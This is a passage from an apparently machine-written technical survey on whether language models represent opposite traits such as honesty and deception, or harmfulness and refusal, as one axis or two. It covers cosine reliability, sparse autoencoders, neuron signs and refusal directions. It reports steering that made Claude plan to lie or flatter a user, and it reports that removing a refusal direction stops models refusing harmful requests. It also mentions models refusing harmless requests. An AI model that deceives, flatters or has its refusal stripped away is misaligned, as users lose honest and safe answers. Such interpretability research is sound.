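A vector computed from a limited number of texts contains sampling error. Let the estimates for the two poles be *a* + *e* and *b* + *f*, where *a* and *b* are the true shifts and *e* and *f* are independent errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are nearly at right angles to everything else, so they add little to the dot product. They do make both vectors longer, which shrinks the cosine toward zero:

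observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*R*ₐ*R*_b), where *R*ₐ = |*a*|²/(|*a*|² + |*e*|²)

*R*ₐ and *R*_b are the reliabilities of the first and second vectors. If each error is as long as the true shift, both reliabilities are 0.5, and exact opposites have an observed cosine of −0.5.

Errors this large are quite possible. Suppose each entry of an activation varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. An average over 100 texts then has an error of about 0.1 per entry. Across 4,096 entries, the error vector has a length of about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, which could be longer than the shift the researcher wants to measure.

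A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the texts at random, computing the vector from each half and comparing the two. Because each half contains less data, the agreement between the two vectors, *r*, understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), corrects for this. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to study how irrelevant text in a prompt changes language models' answers. On one set of exam questions, the halves of each model's results correlated at 0.73 on average, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.84. The lowest reliability among the eight models was 0.75, so noise could not explain why the correlations between different models were close to zero.

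Some trait vectors are less reliable. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) examined three models that produce both text and images. For most steering vectors, the versions computed from random halves of the data had a cosine of at least 0.91 with each other. The exceptions were in two of the models, where the emotion and spatial vectors computed from images had cosines between 0.45 and 0.84. A cosine of 0.45 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.62 for the full vector, so two exact opposites measured with that reliability would have a cosine of about −0.62 instead of −1.

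Reusing the same neutral texts for both poles causes a different error, which raises the cosine. Subtracting the neutral average puts any error in it into both vectors, so they look more similar than they are. In the formula for the poles, this error acts as an extra *m*. The table shows the size of the effect when the true shifts are exact opposites of length 1 and the sampling error of each average has a squared length of 0.5.

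| Neutral texts | Dot product | Squared length of each vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, used for both poles | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | −0.25 |
| The same sample, split in half | −1 | 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Two samples of full size | −1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | −0.5 |

Splitting the sample removes the shared error but doubles the squared error in each half, because each average now uses half as many texts. Dividing the cosine by the reliability (0.4 in the second row and 0.5 in the third) then recovers the true value of −1. The same correction brings the −0.25 in the first row only to −0.5. With a reused sample, even two groups of text that do not differ from neutral text would have a cosine of about +0.5.

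This bias also occurs in brain imaging. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, explain that it arises wherever noise is multiplied by itself. They simulated recordings that contained only noise, slightly correlated between neighboring conditions. The standard method favored one of two models in 76.8% of the simulations. When they multiplied only estimates from independent parts of the data, the method favored each model half the time. This correction makes the estimates more variable, especially when there are only two parts.

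Gene research gives a sense of the effect's size in real data. Watanabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Centering Alters Pathway-Based Transcriptomic Comparisons of Feline and Mouse Kidney Disease*, compared gene activity at two stages of kidney disease in cats, measuring each stage against healthy controls. The cosine was 0.907 when both stages shared controls, and the median was 0.772 when each stage had its own half of the controls. Watanabe and colleagues caution that part of this drop comes from the noise that splitting adds.

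Two vectors can share speakers as well as neutral texts. Kuli's emotion vectors came from the same ten speakers, and the cosines between emotions fell by about a third when each vector in a pair came from a different half of the speakers. Kuli attributes the drop to shared voices, though some of it may be noise from using five speakers instead of ten. With separate speakers, the angry vector had a cosine of only 0.65 with a second angry vector. Its cosine with surprise was 0.60, so the two emotions were almost as similar as two measurements of the same emotion.

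### What a cosine near zero is worth

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) derives how close two random directions usually are to a right angle. For two random vectors of length 1 with *n* entries, the cosine is a sum of *n* products. Each product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*n*², so the sum has a variance of 1/*n* and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. With 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

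A cosine near 0 between an honesty vector and a deception vector may mean that the model represents the two traits separately, but it can also come from noisy measurements, or from exact opposites with an equally long shared component added to both. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found a similar result even for vectors of the same concept. It studied function vectors, which are computed from a model's attention heads and make the model carry out a task, such as naming the opposite of a word. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. An honesty vector from conversations and a deception vector from a quiz could therefore look unrelated only because the formats differ.

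Random vectors are also too lenient a baseline. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean for random vectors, but it may be ordinary for two vectors from the same network, because activations are not spread evenly over all directions. In the emotion classifier that Kuli used, the embeddings of two unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.713 before centering. A better baseline is the typical cosine between vectors for unrelated attributes, extracted from the same model in the same way.

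The cosine between two opposite traits is easier to interpret if we also know the cosine between two measurements of the same trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed trait vectors both as mean differences and with logistic regression. The average cosine between the two methods' vectors was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in a Llama model, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. If a researcher had used one method for honesty and the other for deception in the Qwen model, the cosine might have reached only about −0.80 even if the traits were exact opposites.

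### Right angles depend on the coordinates

Rescaling or mixing the coordinates can change any cosine other than 1 or −1. If we multiply every vector by an invertible matrix *M*, the opposite vectors *v* and −*v* become *Mv* and −*Mv*, which are still exact opposites. But perpendicular vectors may not stay perpendicular. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the vertical coordinate gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6, while doubling the horizontal one gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1), with a cosine of −0.6. These are the three cases in the first table above, so a change of units alone can turn one into another.

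A language model's output does not determine a unique choice of coordinates for its last layer. Token probabilities depend only on the dot products of the final activation λ with the token vectors γ. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing γ with *A*γ and λ with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every dot product the same. Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that there is little reason to expect Euclidean geometry in a model's representation space. It also argues that probe vectors and steering vectors belong to two different spaces. Probes transform like γ when the coordinates change, while differences between activations transform like λ. The cosine between a deception probe and an honesty steering vector therefore depends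 on the choice of coordinates and has no fixed meaning.

Cosine similarity can also hide an opposition if later layers barely respond to some directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that adding such an inert direction to a steering vector changes its angle but, to a first approximation, not its effect on the output. If *u* is an inert vector with the same length as *v* and at a right angle to it, then *v* + *u* and −*v* + *u* have a cosine of 0 but still push the output in opposite ways.

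In tests on two models and five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors. The trait scores of the generated text changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. The added vectors had length 1, so they may have been short compared with the steering vectors.

Golechha and colleagues mainly challenged the work of Park and colleagues, who had reported right angles between concepts at different levels of a hierarchy. For example, they reported that the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". Park and colleagues used whitening, a change of coordinates that removes correlations between the entries of the token vectors and gives every entry the same variance. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on other word lists. Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness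 axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories made of random, unrelated objects showed the same pattern, and so did an untrained matrix of random token vectors.

A toy example shows why. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens and a space of six dimensions, in which whitening can put all the token vectors at right angles to one another and give them length 1. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains tokens *a*, *b* and *c*. Its vector is *a* + *b* + *c*, and the dot product with the difference between two of its members is

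(*a* + *b* + *c*) · (*a* − *b*) = 1 − 1 = 0

The right angle appears even though the category is meaningless. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so the result is only approximate, but with 2,048 dimensions the approximation is close.

A reader of the critique objected that "mammal" is not at a right angle to "animal" in the original plots either, because the claim is about differences between concepts. The joy and sadness plot may not be a direct counterexample, then. The results for random categories and random vectors are harder to dismiss because they show that the method would have found right angles even if the model had no hierarchy of concepts. Park and colleagues may still be right about the hierarchy, but their right angles are weak evidence for it.

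### When steering works but the vector does not match the concept

Two papers at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 give reasons to doubt that two vectors represent honesty and deception just because adding one makes a model more honest and adding the other makes it more deceptive. A researcher might prefer to judge vectors by such effects because their geometry is so easy to misread.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into latents and checking whether the latents for the intended concept were among the 20 strongest. For every combination of four steering methods and five layers, this happened in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance. Vectors computed directly from activations matched some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.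 The vectors that changed behavior most came from gradient-based training and were almost at right angles to the latents for their concepts.

The autoencoder may partly cause the mismatch. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that steering vectors do not resemble the activations that autoencoders are trained on, and that they contain negative amounts of some features. An autoencoder whose latents can't be negative cannot represent these amounts. The problem is worst for contrasts between opposite traits, since an honest-minus-deceptive vector contains deception with a minus sign. Shukla's results therefore show that a vector can steer successfully without matching the latents labeled with the concept, but they do not show that the model lacks the concepts.

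*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion without an autoencoder. In three models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct, it found a subspace (a small set of directions) that could steer wrong judgments toward right ones, as a representation of truth would. But on new examples, a probe reading the subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly and the statement's truth no better than chance. Two vectors can likewise push a model's answers in opposite directions because they act on the choice between "yes" and "no", without representing honesty or deception.

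### A protocol for a fair test

These problems suggest the following procedure for a pair of traits such as honesty and deception.

1. Fix the model, the layer and the token positions in advance. Collect honest and deceptive texts of several kinds, with matching topics, lengths and formats.
2. Collect a separate set of neutral texts for each pole, matched in the same way. Compute each pole's vector from its own neutral set, and do not center the results.
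3. Split the data for each pole in half, including its neutral texts, and use the agreement between the halves to correct the cosine for noise. Report the corrected and uncorrected values.
4. Repeat the calculation for pairs of unrelated attributes and for texts with shuffled labels. The cosine for honesty and deception is informative only if it stands out from these.
5. Calculate *m* and *s*, and check on new texts whether *m* also rises for claims in which nobody's honesty is at stake.
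6. Repeat the comparison in whitened coordinates and with a second text format. An exact opposition should survive the change of coordinates, and a finding about the traits should also survive the change of format.
7. Steer with each pole's vector, with *s* alone and with *m* alone, and score honesty and deception separately each time. Include neutral replies, for which both scores can be low.

A corrected cosine near −1 would support a single signed axis if steering along *s* also raised one trait and lowered the other. If the cosine is near 0, steps 5 and 7 matter most because they help distinguish a hidden axis from two separate features. With a hidden axis, steering along *s* would still move the traits in opposite directions, and steering along *m* would affect neither trait in particular. With two separate features, each pole's own vector would change its own trait without changing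 the other.

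## Do sparse autoencoders find one feature or two for a pair of opposites?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without comparing honest and deceptive text, so a badly chosen comparison can't distort them. But most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activations, so they need two latents for a pair of opposites even when the model uses a single signed axis. We should therefore expect to find one latent for honesty and another for deception whether the model uses one axis or two separate features. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to measure the angle between the latents' directions and test what happens when they change each latent.

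### Why most autoencoders split an axis

The equations in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, are typical. They trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For an activation *x*, the strength of latent *i* and the reconstruction of *x* are

- strength: *f*ᵢ = max(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ, 0)
- reconstruction: *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

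The encoder weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ determine when the latent fires. When it fires, the latent adds to the reconstruction along its decoder direction *d*ᵢ, and *b* is the reconstruction's fixed starting point. Training minimizes the squared error |*x* − *x̂*|² plus λ times the sum of all *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

Suppose a model has a single honesty axis *d*. In the car dealer example, the honest reply is at *b* + 2*d*, the deceptive one at *b* − 2*d* and the neutral one at *b*. A latent with direction *d* has a strength of 2 on the honest reply and 0 on the other two, because the max function turns negative values into 0. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs the deceptive reply as if it were neutral. It needs a second latent with direction −*d* to reconstruct the deceptive reply correctly.

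The autoencoder could also move the starting point to *b* − 2*d*, so that a single latent covers the whole axis with strengths of 0, 2 and 4. The sparsity penalty would be high if most text is neutral, because the latent would be active almost all the time. It would be low if most text sits at one end and the starting point is there. For a model that is honest by default, the autoencoder might learn a latent for deception and make honesty part of the starting point. The lack of an honesty latent would then be weak evidence that the model has no representation of honesty.

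Sparsity does not require non-negative strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive three common autoencoders from sparse coding, the older problem of approximating a vector with a few dictionary entries. Each latent starts with a raw score *u*, and the autoencoder chooses the strength *z* that minimizes ½(*z* − *u*)² plus a penalty:

- **ReLU:** the penalty is λ*z*, which gives *z* = max(*u* − λ, 0).
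- **JumpReLU:** the penalty is λ for any *z* other than 0. Keeping *u* costs λ and dropping it costs *u*²/2, so the latent keeps scores of at least √(2λ).
- **TopK:** at most *k* latents may be active, so the *k* largest scores survive.

All three also require *z* ≥ 0. If *u* = −3 and λ = 0.5, this forces *z* to be 0 in every case. Without the requirement, the first penalty would give −2.5. The second would give −3, because dropping the score would add 4.5 to the loss and keeping it would add only 0.5. Non-negative strengths make sense for a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, since a text can't mention the bridge fewer than zero times, but they are a poor fit for a signed axis.

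The split is easy to demonstrate on artificial data. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from known signed axes and measured how far each autoencoder's strengths had to be rescaled to match the true values. An autoencoder limited to non-negative strengths, with 128 latents, had an average scaling error of 0.44 on the positive side of the axes and 1.05 on the negative. Doubling the number of latents reduced the errors to 0.05 and 0.07. An autoencoder with signed strengths did about as well with 128 latents.

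### Why correlations miss the split

Even if two latents are halves of one axis, their strengths may be only weakly negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.467 for mood scales cut off at zero. Latents are above zero much more rarely than those scales, which pushes their correlation closer to 0.

Let *z* be the position on the axis, distributed as it was for the mood scales. Each latent fires only when *z* passes a threshold *t* on its own side, and its strength is the distance beyond the threshold:

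- *P* = max(*z* − *t*, 0)
- *N* = max(−*z* − *t*, 0)

As in the earlier derivation, the covariance is minus the square of the average strength. For *t* = 2, the average strength is 0.0085 and the variance is 0.0057, so the correlation is −0.0085²/0.0057, or about −0.013.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.467 |
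| 1 | 16% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.013 |
| 3 | 0.13% | −0.0007 |

The two latents are exact opposites in every row. A JumpReLU autoencoder keeps the whole score once it passes the threshold, but the value for *t* = 2 is still hardly more noticeable, at −0.023.

Real latents can fire even less often. In the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The smallest dictionary had about a million latents, so an average latent in it fires on less than 0.03% of tokens. If two such latents never fire together, the correlation between their on–off patterns is about −0.0003, and a researcher would need tens of millions of tokens to distinguish it from 0.

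Counting how often the latents fire together is a more sensitive test. Two independent latents that each fire on 2.3% of tokens should fire together about 520 times in a million tokens, whereas two halves of an axis never do. But latents that never fire together aren't necessarily halves of an axis, because the same may be true of unrelated latents, such as one for recipes and one for train timetables.

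### What the decoder angle can show

The angle between the decoder directions is a better test because it does not depend on how often the latents fire. Two halves of one axis have the directions *d* and −*d*, with a cosine of −1. There is no reason to expect latents for unrelated topics, such as recipes and timetables, to point in opposite directions.

The sparsity penalty can still hide an opposition. In the earlier case, honest replies are at *m* + *s* and deceptive ones at *m* − *s*, with *m* and *s* both of length 1. An autoencoder could use one latent for *m*, one for *s* and one for −*s*. Each reply would activate two of them, for a total penalty of 2λ. With one latent for *m* + *s* and another for *m* − *s*, each reply would activate only one, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. This second solution has the lower penalty, but its two decoder directions are at a right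 angle instead of opposite each other. Zhu and colleagues describe a related effect, feature absorption, in which an autoencoder merges two concepts into one latent because one of them always implies the other.

Searching for opposed pairs can turn up pairs that are opposed only by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the most opposed partner of a given direction typically has a cosine of about −0.09, roughly four standard deviations below zero. A researcher who finds pairs this way should compare them with the best matches in a random dictionary. Chance matches are less of a concern when the two latents are chosen in advance for what they respond to.

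The number of latents is also not a count of the model's features. Wieciech and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries, and that larger autoencoders reveal new latents. A finding about one pair of latents should therefore be shown to hold across several training runs and dictionary sizes.

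### Giving latents a sign

The AbsTopK autoencoder is a small change to TopK that keeps the *k* scores with the largest absolute values, including their signs, so one latent can add either *d* or −*d*. Zhu and colleagues trained it on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and compared it with TopK and JumpReLU. The table gives results for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
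|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disabling one category without harming others | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Classifying texts from a few latents | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Safety on harmful requests after steering (17.0 before) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge after steering (77.3 before) | 75.9 | 75.2 | 75.0 |

In one version of the first test, a classifier has learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researcher removes latents linked to gender, and the score is how much of the possible improvement this achieves. AbsTopK had the best score on the first two tests at all eight combinations of model and layer. It also scored best in most comparisons on the other benchmark tasks.

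These results do not show how often a latent represents two opposites. The only direct evidence is one latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. All the autoencoders had the same number of latents relative to the size of the model, but signed strengths let each latent add either *d* or −*d*, which doubles the number of directions a dictionary can add. Part of the improvement could come from this extra capacity, so a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents would have been a useful control.

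Only the test on harmful requests, from the HarmBench benchmark, concerns a behavioral trait. The other tasks concern attributes such as gender, profession, sentiment, topic and language. Zhu and colleagues used HarmBench to measure how well steering made answers safer. They do not report whether steering with the opposite sign of the same latent made answers more harmful, which a test of a signed safety axis would require.

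Wieciech and colleagues controlled for capacity by comparing a sign-aware gated autoencoder with a non-negative autoencoder that had twice as many latents (32,768 instead of 16,384). Each latent in the sign-aware autoencoder can be positive or negative, with a dead zone around zero, and uses the same decoder direction for both signs. They trained it on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at three sites in each model. With about 64 latents active per token, it reconstructed activations at least as well as the larger autoencoder at three of the six sites and almost as well at the others. The share of latents that never fired was also 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware autoencoder.

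Depending on the site, 8% to 77% of the signed latents fired often enough on both sides for their strengths to be calibrated. To test whether the two sides had opposite meanings, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 of these latents and gave two language models 12 text excerpts from each side, without identifying the latent or sign. The models described each side and then classified how the two sides were related.

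| Pairs shown to the judges | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two opposed latents of a non-negative autoencoder | 63% |
| Random pairs | 65% |

The judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 (1.5%) of the 135 sign-aware latents on which they reached a consensus, compared with 0% of random pairs. One of the two had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. The judges recognized all four clear oppositions that the researchers had planted as a check. But both judges found the two sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the latents, so some oppositions may have been too obscure to name.

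The low rate makes sense given what the autoencoder is trained to do. If two features never occur together and their directions have a cosine of *c*, where *c* is zero or negative, the best single direction for both loses a share (1 + *c*)/2 of their squared length. The loss is 0 for exact opposites, 20% for a cosine of −0.6 and 50% for a right angle. Training therefore favors pairing opposed directions, but when latents are scarce, it may still put two unrelated features, such as deception and French cooking, on opposite sides of one signed latent.

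The decoder angle has the same problem. The opposed latents in the third row were paired by the cosine of their directions, but they were no more related in meaning than random pairs. The closer those cosines were to −1, the more this counts against the angle. At a minimum, a negative cosine is no substitute for checking what each latent responds to.

Wieciech and colleagues also made a strong positive and a strong negative change to each latent and compared the effects on next-token probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A score of 1 means the two effects were exact opposites, and a negative score means they resembled each other. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.49 and −0.35, because both changes mostly disrupted the prediction in similar ways. When the researchers drove two opposed latents of a non-negative autoencoder against each other, the scores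 were between −0.71 and −0.38.

The high score for signed latents is weak evidence that their two sides have opposite meanings. Adding *d* and adding −*d* have roughly opposite effects along any direction to which the model responds strongly, and the audit found that most of these latents had unrelated content on their two sides. The result for the pairs is more useful because it shows that two latents with opposed directions do not necessarily work as the two halves of one axis.

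Wieciech and colleagues did not test any behavioral trait. They used Pythia-1B, which was not trained as a chat assistant, and excluded models trained to follow instructions. Traits such as honesty might behave differently from the latents in their sample.

### Honesty and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for secrecy, sycophantic praise, manipulation, treacherous turns, and openness and honesty. Many of the latents changed the model's behavior when fixed at a high value. With the secrecy latent at five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. When the sycophantic praise latent was instead set to five times its maximum, Claude called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell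 the roses" an unmatched genius.

In another experiment, the model was asked to forget a word. It can't delete a word from its context, but by default it claimed to have done so. Raising the openness-and-honesty latent produced an accurate answer. So did raising a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which led the model to give the word and explain that it could not forget it.

This is weak evidence that honesty and deception are separate. The autoencoders' latent activations could not be negative, so they would have needed two latents to represent both directions of a single axis. The corrected answer also fits both hypotheses, because adding honesty along a shared axis is the same as removing deception. The internal-conflict latent had a similar effect, so correcting a false answer does not show that a latent is the opposite of deception.

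Two other results give mixed evidence on whether the latents have opposites. When the researchers set a latent for AI assistants to minus two times its maximum, the model called itself a person instead of an AI. This looks like an opposite, even though the autoencoder never produces negative strengths. But when they raised a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. If hatred and its rejection were ends of one axis, pushing so hard toward hatred should have suppressed the condemnation. Each result comes from a single example, at strengths the model would not reach by itself.

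The angle between the secrecy and honesty latents would be more informative. Both are in the dictionary of a million latents, so anyone who has it could easily calculate the angle. Templeton and colleagues used angles to find latents similar to one they were already interested in. No one seems to have published the angle between an honesty latent and a deception latent in the same dictionary, for Claude or any other model. Researchers have compared honesty directions found by other methods, but those comparisons depend on the contrasts used to build the directions.

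Outsiders could make the measurement on open models. Public dictionaries exist for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both. Several latents may respond to different kinds of deception, so a researcher should compare every honesty latent with every deception latent.

### Deception features in Qwen3-4B

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used a transcoder to look for deception in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of one block of the network from its input, using a few features at a time. This lets researchers trace how a feature in one layer contributes to features in later layers. They gave the model 100 prompts that contained a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, followed by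 a user asking for the word. They counted an answer as deceptive if it withheld the word.

Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they traced features linked to negation, concealment and secrecy, and kept those that could flip an answer when steered. This gave 112 features. They then steered the ten that occurred most often:

| Steering | Withheld answers that became disclosures | Disclosures that became withheld answers |
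|---|---|---|
| Against the features | 100% | 0% |
| Toward the features | 50% | 21% |

If disclosure and concealment were opposite ends of one axis, steering toward concealment should never make the model reveal the word. But it did in half of the cases where the model had withheld it. The ten features may not form one axis, or the steering may have been strong enough to damage the model's behavior. The researchers tested only one strength, multiplying each feature's activation by six, so either explanation is possible.

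The effect of pushing against the features is also hard to interpret. By the formula that Lim and colleagues give, a feature with activation *x* changes to *x* − 5*x* = −4*x*, so the steering made the concealment features strongly negative. The experiment doesn't show whether setting them to 0 would have been enough. If so, disclosure would be the model's default once nothing pushes it to conceal, but if only negative values worked, this would favor a signed axis.

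Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the most connections to the others. Steering against this pair alone turned every withheld answer into a disclosure, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the top ten. Steering toward it turned 17.3% of disclosures into withheld answers, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. Concealment in this task depends heavily on a few features, but the study did not test whether openness has a matching set. The task has only two outcomes, which limits the output to one axis, and a model that keeps a password secret because it was told to is not necessarily lying.

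### The two sides of a neuron

Researchers can also look for signed axes in individual neurons, which do not require a trained dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matched verbs to their subjects, and that explanations based on neurons were as compact as those based on autoencoder latents.

In many current models, a neuron can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the vector that such a neuron adds to the model's activation as

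Swish(*g*) × *u* × *w*

where *w* is the neuron's output direction, and *g* (the gate) and *u* are two scores computed from the current activation. The Swish function, *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*)), is close to *g* when *g* is large and slightly negative when *g* is below zero. If *g* = 2 and *u* = −4, the neuron adds about −7*w*. If *g* = −1 and *u* = −4, it adds about 1.1*w*. One neuron can therefore push in two opposite directions, and it can reach each of them in two ways.

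Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that shows examples for each of the four combinations of signs. They describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output direction matches the word "again".

| Gate *g* | Score *u* | Effect on "again" | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | raises it | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | lowers it | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
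| negative | positive | lowers it | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | raises it | "again" is likely, as after "once" |

The second row accounts for 67.7% of the neuron's activations and the last for 17.3%. One could read these two rows as a rough opposition between "again" and competing adverbs, although Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious link between the adverbs and "again". The other two rows do not fit that reading. The neuron raises "again" in two quite different contexts, so the increase alone does not show which context caused it.

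Recent work on whether neurons are interpretable also treats the two signs separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the claim as being that about 90% of neuron sides, counting positive and negative separately, have one main job. The jobs on a neuron's two sides could still be opposites, or as unrelated as the two sides of most signed latents in the audit. inneratom-ai's objection is about scale. In tests on 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them, about 20 times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

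Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure would not include a neuron that contributes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because a neuron never has both signs on the same token.

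In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output direction. A negative value here does not mean the absence or the opposite of "John". Likewise, if a neuron's positive side responds to deception, a researcher has to examine its negative side separately before treating a negative value as a sign of honesty.

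## Is refusal the other end of harmfulness?

Experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal show that many chat models represent them as different features. The two are easy to confuse because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a trained model mostly refuses the requests it classifies as harmful. Harmfulness and refusal are not opposites either, because classifying a request as harmful normally leads to a refusal.

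### The single refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction from the activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

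When the vector was active, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and give danger as the usual reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger instead.

Their contrast could not settle the question. Suppose that recognizing harm shifts an activation by *h*, that deciding to refuse shifts it by *r*, and that the shifts add up:

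| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | *r* |
| Harmful request | *h* | *h* + *r* |

Harmful requests that the model refuses are in the bottom right cell, and harmless requests that it answers are in the top left. Subtracting the top left average from the bottom right average gives *h* + *r*, which mixes the two shifts. Separating them also requires the model's mistakes, which fill the other two cells. Comparing two cells in the same row isolates *r*, and comparing two in the same column isolates *h*.

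### Sorting the model's mistakes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four cells. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template that chat software adds after each request. They chose these points because refusal seemed to depend on the template tokens, even though the model has read the whole request before it reaches them.

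They then checked whether the model's mistakes were closer to the harmful requests it refused or to the harmless requests it answered.

| Mistake | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | harmful, refused | harmless, answered |
| Harmless request that the model refused | harmless, answered | harmful, refused |

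At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighboring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake (refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones) grouped by harmfulness in every model.

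*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. A model that misclassified a harmful request as harmless would answer it, and the activations would be close to those for harmless requests. This explanation requires the model to classify the request correctly and then reverse that classification within a few template tokens, which is possible but seems unlikely.

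The pattern at the end of the prompt may also not hold everywhere. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that harmless requests that a model wrongly refused overlapped with requests it answered. This matches what Zhao and colleagues saw at the end of the request, but not at the end of the prompt.

### Asking about harm while steering

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the directions by counting refusals. They needed a task in which a model would answer differently depending on whether the added direction represented harmfulness or refusal.

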